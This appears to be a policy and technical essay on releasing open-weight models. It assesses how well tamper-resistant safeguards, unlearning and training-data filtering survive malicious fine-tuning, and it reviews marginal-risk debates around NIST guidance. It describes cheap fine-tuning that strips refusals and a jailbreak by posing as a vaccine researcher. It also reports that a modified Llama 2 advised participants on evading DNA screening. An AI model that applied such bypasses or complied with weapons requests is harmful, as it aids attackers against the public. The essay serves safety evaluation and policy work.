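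The published figures fell within the range of the repeated runs. But an attacker can run the attack five times and keep the best model, so the relevant figure is the maximum, as it is for $C^*$. Averaging over different attacks has the same problem. The main result for TAR in the version that Qi and colleagues examined was an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of one method on one dataset. Only two of the 28 used a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute and largely broke the safeguard, so they had little weight in the average. That version claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while the revised paper claims resistance to hundreds.

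When someone other than the inventor attacks a safeguard, the most resistance Casper and colleagues know of is also roughly several hundred fine-tuning steps. Inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples.

Better benchmarks could narrow this gap. A 2026 framework, *TamperTest*, measures a model's safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning, whereas earlier tests measured only at the start and the end. It combines these measurements into one score, the tamper resistance integral, so that testers can compare models. Its developers used it to test several open-weight models, and they too found ways in which existing defences fail.

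### Why unlearning often hides knowledge

Unlearning means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. RMU, for example, pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards random noise, and is designed to leave its activity on other text unchanged. In the table above, RMU lowered the biosecurity score most of the way to chance, and the attacks reversed nearly all of that drop.

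The model may have recovered by relearning the material from the attacker's data, or it may never have lost it. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on data that did not contain the supposedly forgotten material, which could not restore knowledge that was really gone. After training on 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model regained most of its biosecurity score after training on text that its developers had not tried to make it forget.

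An earlier release of TAR could be bypassed without any training. Putting the questions in the model's normal chat format and reading its full answers, instead of only its choice of letter, raised its score from about 25% to over 45%. The original test had partly measured whether the model would pick the right letter, which the researchers had mistaken for a measure of what it knew. A later release fixed this weakness but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

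These results suggest that the safeguard blocks some routes to the knowledge while leaving it in place. Training applied after pretraining seems to change too little of the model to remove the knowledge. A developer who reports that a model has "unlearned" virology should therefore show that its virology score stays low after fine-tuning on unrelated data, a test that takes little compute.

### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

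Fine-tuning cannot recover hidden knowledge of harmful material from a model that never learned it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of words), some with filtered training data and some without.

The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 biology papers. Over 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and are kept without further review. A small classifier, trained on examples that experts and a language model labelled, then selects which of the remaining documents to remove. The strictest version of the filter skips the classifier and removes everything the word search flags, which is 8 to 9% of the documents. Even with the classifier, filtering takes less than 1% of the computing needed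 to train the model.

A program that always picks the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. They found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

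The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on two passes through the biology papers, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, a test that TAR and RepNoise had failed, did not raise the filtered models' scores at all. This is good evidence that the filter had kept the knowledge out.

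By July 2026 this seems to have become the common view in the field. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), calls careful filtering of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from open weights. It lists reliable unlearning as a research problem and warns against relying on prevention alone once weights are public. More than 100 people contributed to it, but Casper was one of the lead writers, so it is not wholly independent of the *Deep Ignorance* results.

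There are good reasons not to read too much into the 10,000-step result. The models were small and not competitive with others of their size, and the people who built the defence also chose the attacks. The hostile training used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training, an amount O'Brien and colleagues themselves describe as not very large. This training took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates would cost about $200. The post's author knows of no rigorous study of how resistance changes with model size.

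The data may cost an attacker more than the computing. Making the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and real weapons data would probably be harder to obtain than this fairly harmless substitute. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data could require tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time, although nobody has measured the effort needed to produce a useful hazardous dataset. If somebody shares such a dataset, the next attacker pays only for the computing.

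### What a filter cannot stop

Filtering training data keeps knowledge out of a model's weights, but a user can still supply it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a method that disrupts the model's processing of harmful text, stopped them from using the abstract. But circuit breaking is easy to undo, and no tested combination of defences worked once a model had been fine-tuned and was given the abstract with each question.

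Researchers disagree about how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues expect the model to add little when a search tool can find the missing information, because a person could use the same tool without the model. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field. The same could be true of models, so a filtered model might make poorer use of what it finds, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models. A filter's usefulness depends on whether this is true, because an attacker would naturally give the model a browser.

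Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text got models that were sometimes easier to turn towards harm. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, whereas a model can be rude or obliging without any specific knowledge. If so, filtering may keep a model ignorant of virology but will not make its refusals survive fine-tuning. The details of the filter also matter. Casper and colleagues class the one OpenAI used for gpt-oss as ineffective. O'Brien and colleagues also tried combining filtering with teaching their models false biology, which often raised the scores it was supposed to lower.

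A safeguard that resists only fine-tuning leaves a model open to other attacks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 evaluation of three small open-weight models, points out that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources than retraining requires. Two of the three models had special protections, one from safety measures during its original training and the other from a self-destructive defence.

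### Defences that keep part of the model locked

Some newer defences get their strength from a part of the model that the user isn't supposed to touch. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, published in August, add a small component after the model's last layer. Fine-tuning works by sending an error signal backwards through the model, and the component is there to block that signal for harmful examples. It transforms the model's internal state $h$ (a row of numbers) using a fixed symmetric matrix $W$:

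$$O(h) = (h W h^{\mathsf{T}})\,h$$

Every term in the derivative of this expression contains $hW$. If the developer chooses $W$ so that $hW = 0$ for harmful examples, the derivative is zero and the earlier layers learn nothing from those examples. A second component undoes the effect on the output, so the model still runs normally. In practice $hW$ is only close to zero, so the developer sets a threshold for what to block.

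Across six combinations of model and dataset, harmful fine-tuning left the attack success rate close to its pre-release level. The assumed attacker has one graphics processor and about 100 harmful examples. More importantly, Huang and colleagues exclude attackers who delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected component. They argue that these attacks take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning, but the difference depends on how well the developer has locked the component, and the paper does not offer a finished method for locking it.

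Ordinary open weights have no such lock, since the user controls the whole file and the software that runs it. Huang and colleagues describe the release they study as "partially protected". Developers might lock a component by encrypting it or tying it to special hardware, or keep some layers on their own servers. Casper and colleagues do not count such releases as open-weight in the usual sense, because users can't run the full model independently, but they see a possible role for them as a stage before full release. Current tools for running encrypted models can only practically handle tens of millions of parameters. If a developer relies on a locked part, the release decision has to cover what happens when someone breaks the lock, and outside researchers lose some of the access that makes open weights useful to them.

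### What a release decision can credit

A tamper-resistant safeguard is worth whatever it adds to the attacker's costs. Let $K$ be the lowest cost of turning the model into one that the developer would not release, and $K'$ the same cost with the safeguard in place. For an attacker with budget $B$, the safeguard changes the decision only if

$$K \le B < K'$$

OpenAI assumed that an attacker modifying gpt-oss would have a seven-figure computing budget. That attacker could easily afford $200 of fine-tuning, and could also afford a dataset as expensive as WMDP. A filter might well stop someone with a few thousand dollars and no training in biology, but only until a better-funded attacker publishes a modified copy. That delay is still useful, and ordinary customers also won't undo the filter by accident when they fine-tune the model for their own work.

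Qi and colleagues compare the kind of claim a developer can honestly make about safeguards to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating means a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. An equivalent claim about a model would state which attacks the testers tried, how much data and computing power they used, how many times they repeated each attack, and the worst result. Tse and colleagues argue that developers need to set the margin of safety differently for open weights. The variation in results between repeated attacks would be one sensible basis for setting it.

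Tests of a model trained on filtered data should include giving it a browser and training it on the removed material, since a serious attacker would try both. The highest score from these tests already reflects any protection the filter gave, so the developer should not lower the risk estimate further because of the filtering.

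## Marginal risk and the objections of open-model advocates

Few advocates of open models deny that people will modify published weights, sometimes for bad ends. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, a think tank's submission to NIST, Jung (2024) called the first draft of AI 800-1 "inherently hostile" to open models, but agreed that a release gives malicious users nearly full access, including the ability to fine-tune. In *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1*, Ball (2024) complained that nine of the draft's 14 example safeguards were incompatible with open models. Ball also asked NIST to cover new methods for stopping people from fine-tuning safeguards away, which suggests that Ball expected some people to try.

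Open-model advocates dispute what developers should compare the worst case with and who should have to act on it, rather than the assumption of malicious fine-tuning itself.

### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

A dangerous capability means little until somebody compares it with what people can do already. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made this case in detail. The 25 authors include staff of Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Meta and Mozilla AI, writing in a personal capacity. They ask how much open models add to the risk of deliberate misuse, beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Their analysis has six steps:

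1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist without them, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

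Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They add that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, but it isn't enough by itself to show that open models increase the risk.

The framework does not always favour openness. Using it, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for software that finds security holes automatically, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Malicious fine-tuning of open image models to depict particular individuals had already done clear harm, and once somebody shared such a model, non-experts could use it far more easily than Photoshop.

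The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which is part of the Department of Commerce like NIST, adopted a similar framework in a July 2024 report on open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to keep collecting evidence and stay ready to act. The NTIA also accepted that open weights make safeguards easier to circumvent and that a release is irreversible in practice.

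NIST had published its first draft four days earlier, and Jung called the two documents' positions "irreconcilable". That seems too strong. The NTIA was advising on whether the government should restrict releases, while NIST was advising developers on what to do voluntarily, and a company can withhold a model without being legally required to.

### A hackathon with no search-only group

The best-known experiment on modified open weights and biological weapons shows why the baseline matters. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues recruited 17 people to play would-be bioterrorists who state their intentions openly. The participants spent one to three hours asking two versions of Llama 2 how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus because most people now have some immunity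 to its descendants, so it would be unlikely to cause another pandemic.

One version was Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model, and the other was a copy that someone had already fine-tuned, for about $200, to stop refusing requests. Gopal and colleagues trained this copy further on virology papers for about $20, but this made no appreciable difference to its abilities. Meta's version refused almost all the openly malicious requests, while the modified version nearly always complied. No participant obtained all the information needed to get the virus, though one came very close.

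Every participant could use both models and the web. The study had no group with only a search engine, so nobody can tell how much of the progress came from the models. This is Kapoor and colleagues' main complaint. They credit the study with identifying the threat clearly and discussing some existing defences, but find the other four steps missing.

The experiment compared the modified model with the shipped one and gave good evidence that refusals don't survive fine-tuning. It is weak evidence about how much Llama 2 would have helped a terrorist, because it didn't compare the modified model with the baseline $C_0$.

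Gopal and colleagues anticipated part of the objection by not claiming that the information was unavailable elsewhere. They argued that a model that summarises and explains it makes a plan look feasible sooner, and that this changes what people attempt. That is plausible, but they could have used a control group to measure the time saved. Their warning was also mainly about future models, whose abilities they extrapolated from Llama 2's.

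Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that did compare models with the internet and found no significant increase in access to the relevant information. Those results applied to the models of the time, and by 2025 several developers could no longer rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices. The 2024 results are therefore a poor guide to what a fine-tuned version of a current model would add.

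### When every release raises the baseline

Even if a developer measures the baseline properly, the next developer will have to measure it again, because the first developer's model is now part of it.

In the invented example from the start, the best help already available scored 40, and the developer would publish any model whose worst case was less than 10 points above that. Imagine five releases in a row, each 9 points above the best model already public. The scores are 49, 58, 67, 76 and 85, and every release passes. A single developer who went from 40 to 85 in one step would have kept the weights private under the same rule. After $n$ releases the baseline is

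$$C_0^{(n)} = C_0^{(0)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is what release $i$ added. A limit on each $\delta_i$ puts no limit on the sum. Nobody in the example has made a mistake, or even been careless.

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2024), commenting on the first draft, recommended regularly updating assessments of marginal risk as more capable models become openly available. Kapoor and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan were among those who signed the comment. This is correct for any single decision, because if four similar models are already public, withholding a fifth prevents only the risk that the fifth would add. But if everyone follows the advice, each release lowers the marginal risk of releasing the next model, so the standard for release loosens over time.

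The same comment points out that attackers can get more out of older models by building agents around them or using more computing power on each task, which also raises the baseline. But these techniques work on the new model too, so a fair comparison has to apply the same techniques to both models, including the same fine-tuning.

One remedy is to set a fixed limit on risk as well. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) makes five requests, the first of which is that companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure it. The Center wanted firmer guidance, while most of the other commenters discussed here wanted more room for open models. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss, checking it against a "High" threshold as well as against other open models. A fixed limit would stop the series described above at some point, provided developers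 don't move it when a popular model comes close. It works less well once someone has published a model beyond the limit, because later developers who hold back then prevent little harm.

### Defences outside the model

A model can explain how to make a weapon, but the attacker still needs materials, laboratory skill and a way to deliver it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue in their March 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, that many of the best defences belong outside the model. The comment from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy applies this view to NIST's draft. Disinformation is usually best stopped on social media platforms, and many cyberattacks by securing the software they target. Developers could give the maintainers of critical software early access to a model so that they can find and fix vulnerabilities first.

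Defenses outside the model should appeal to anyone who assumes malicious fine-tuning, because an attacker can remove a model's refusals by retraining it but can't undo a patch already applied to a server that way. The U.S. AI Safety Institute accepted much of the argument for such defenses in its January 2025 draft, which says that controls on physical materials may matter substantially more than the model. The draft also suggests that developers work with scientists on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

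How much protection this gives depends on the kind of harm. For fake sexual images, Kapoor and colleagues themselves thought good defences would be hard to find. The models run on a phone or laptop, and people can share the pictures through encrypted channels even if large platforms remove them. In biology, Gopal and colleagues point out that variants of the COVID-19 virus spread around the world in weeks, while countermeasures took more than a year. The modified Llama 2 also gave some participants suggestions for evading DNA screening, so a model can help an attacker get past external defences.

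In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the marginal risk for cybersecurity was low. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Models then were much weaker than today's, so a developer deciding now has to check those assumptions again.

Timing is the other difficulty, because attackers can download a model on the day of its release, whereas hospitals and water companies may take years to replace old software. Developers deciding whether to release a model can reasonably count defences that already work, and perhaps those that will be ready before anyone has fine-tuned the model for an attack, but they shouldn't count defences that somebody still ought to build.

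### Closed models are exposed too

Keeping weights private doesn't remove the risk of malicious fine-tuning. Many companies let customers fine-tune closed models, and the ten-example attack that stripped Llama 2 of its refusals also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, concludes from this in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open weights addresses one route but does not fix the underlying vulnerability. Users can also get past refusals with jailbreaks. One of Gopal and colleagues' participants did this with Meta's version by posing as a vaccine researcher, as the modified version had advised.

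Restricting access to weights can also fail. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers under a non-commercial licence, and they soon leaked. NIST conceded in its first draft that limiting access works only if the organisation can prevent theft.

Still, a company can monitor a hosted model and withdraw its fine-tuning service, which nobody can do with published weights. The NTIA acknowledged that users also bypass the safeguards of closed models, but noted that API systems have ways to limit this.

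These facts are a reason to apply the assumption more widely. A company that sells fine-tuning should test what customers could make with it, and one with poor security should test what a thief could do with the weights. Keeping the weights private still carries some risk, so publishing them adds less risk than it otherwise would. How much less depends on the company's monitoring and security, which outsiders usually can't inspect.

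Gomes also warns that restrictions push people towards places where nobody can supervise them. As evidence, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that people evade bans, but they are indirect evidence because neither involves withholding a model's weights. A more relevant fact is that Hugging Face hosted over two million public models by 2025, since a person who can't get one model will try others.

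As an alternative, Gomes proposes controls built into chips, such as logs of training runs and limits on unverified computing. These would apply directly to modified models. But Gomes also says that the most dangerous modifications need negligible computing power, and a limit low enough to catch a training run on ten examples would catch nearly everyone. Older chips without the controls would also remain in use.

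### Who has to answer for a modified model

Developers of open models also object that they can't be responsible for everything strangers do with their work. SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, told NIST that its rule on managing risk before release would be "even harder (if not impossible)" for open developers to follow. It expected people to take "managed" to mean no possibility of harm. It also noted that states had begun writing NIST's voluntary guidance into law, as Colorado had with its AI act.

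The AI Alliance argued that NIST's approach would make developers micromanage the businesses that use their models. It wanted NIST either to cover everyone in the supply chain or to ask less of the original developer. It accepted that open developers should red-team their models for misuse and fine-tune them appropriately before release, though these steps would improve only the model as shipped.

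Testing a modified version once, before release, is a much smaller demand than taking responsibility for every later use. Gopal and colleagues went further and proposed that developers who release weights be liable for damage above a catastrophic threshold, whoever causes it, and be required to carry insurance. They reasoned that the person who made the modified copy would often be anonymous. Someone can reject that proposal and still think a developer should know what the modified model can do.

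The test need not be expensive for small developers either. The definition in NIST's drafts covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters. The January draft suggests starting with cheap automated tests and paying for precise ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. Removing Llama 2's refusals cost $200. If a model still scores far below existing ones after that step, its developer probably has little reason to continue. Training a model in harmful skills and hiring biologists to check the results costs far more, but that expense would fall mainly on developers whose models are near or beyond the best already available.

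The second draft met several, but not all, of the critics' requests. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society (2024) had commented jointly on the first draft, and the Center for Democracy & Technology called the second "a marked improvement". In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation had requested guidelines tailored to both open and closed models.

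| Request | Who made it | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Judge marginal risk | The AI Alliance, SIIA, Jung, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy | Applies it to the whole document |
| Cover the rest of the supply chain | The AI Alliance, SIIA, Center for Democracy & Technology | Adds a section on eight other groups, from cloud providers to the public |
| Don't treat published weights as a failure to prevent theft | The AI Alliance, Ball | Asks for protection against unauthorised access only "if necessary" |
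| Weigh the benefits of release | The AI Alliance, Jung | Lets expected benefits affect how much risk a developer tolerates |
| Separate or tailored guidance for open models | Jung, Center for Data Innovation | Keeps one document, with some advice specific to open weights |

Some of that specific advice concerns modified models. Developers who publish weights should maintain a way to hear about misuse and work with hosting platforms to deal with "distributions that are intended to increase misuse". A platform such as Hugging Face could presumably remove a copy fine-tuned for attacks, which would make it harder to find, but people who had already downloaded it would still have it.

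### Counting the benefits

An assessment that measures only harm will always favour keeping weights private, so critics also want to count the benefits, several of which Kapoor and colleagues describe. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient data to another company. Researchers can study a model's internal workings and repeat an experiment years later, when a company might have retired a closed model. Smaller firms can build products without depending on a few suppliers, and people outside those suppliers get a say in how models behave. The attacks on safeguards described earlier also depended heavily on open weights.

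Gomes argues that open models also benefit poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those have the graphics processors that AI needs. Elsewhere, an open model small enough for ordinary servers may be the only one that a government can adapt without relying on a foreign provider. Gomes admits that openness also lets people remove a model's safeguards.

These benefits have limits. Kapoor and colleagues note that some research also needs the training data, which developers often keep private, and that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration in the chip market. They also say that their framework can't settle a release decision by itself, because it has no way of weighing benefits against risks. Critics were therefore asking NIST to weigh the two before anyone had worked out how.

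Gopal and colleagues think that above some level of danger, the risks of openness outweigh its benefits. They argue that societies don't give everyone access to nuclear reactors, even though open experimentation might improve the designs. They accept that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached that level.

The benefits of a release should also be measured against what public models already offer. If a developer argues that a release adds little risk because similar models are already public, the same reasoning suggests that it may add little benefit, since hospitals and researchers can use those models too. But added risk and added benefit can differ. A model trained on filtered data might be much better than public models at working with medical records and no better at virology, which would make the case for publishing its weights unusually good.
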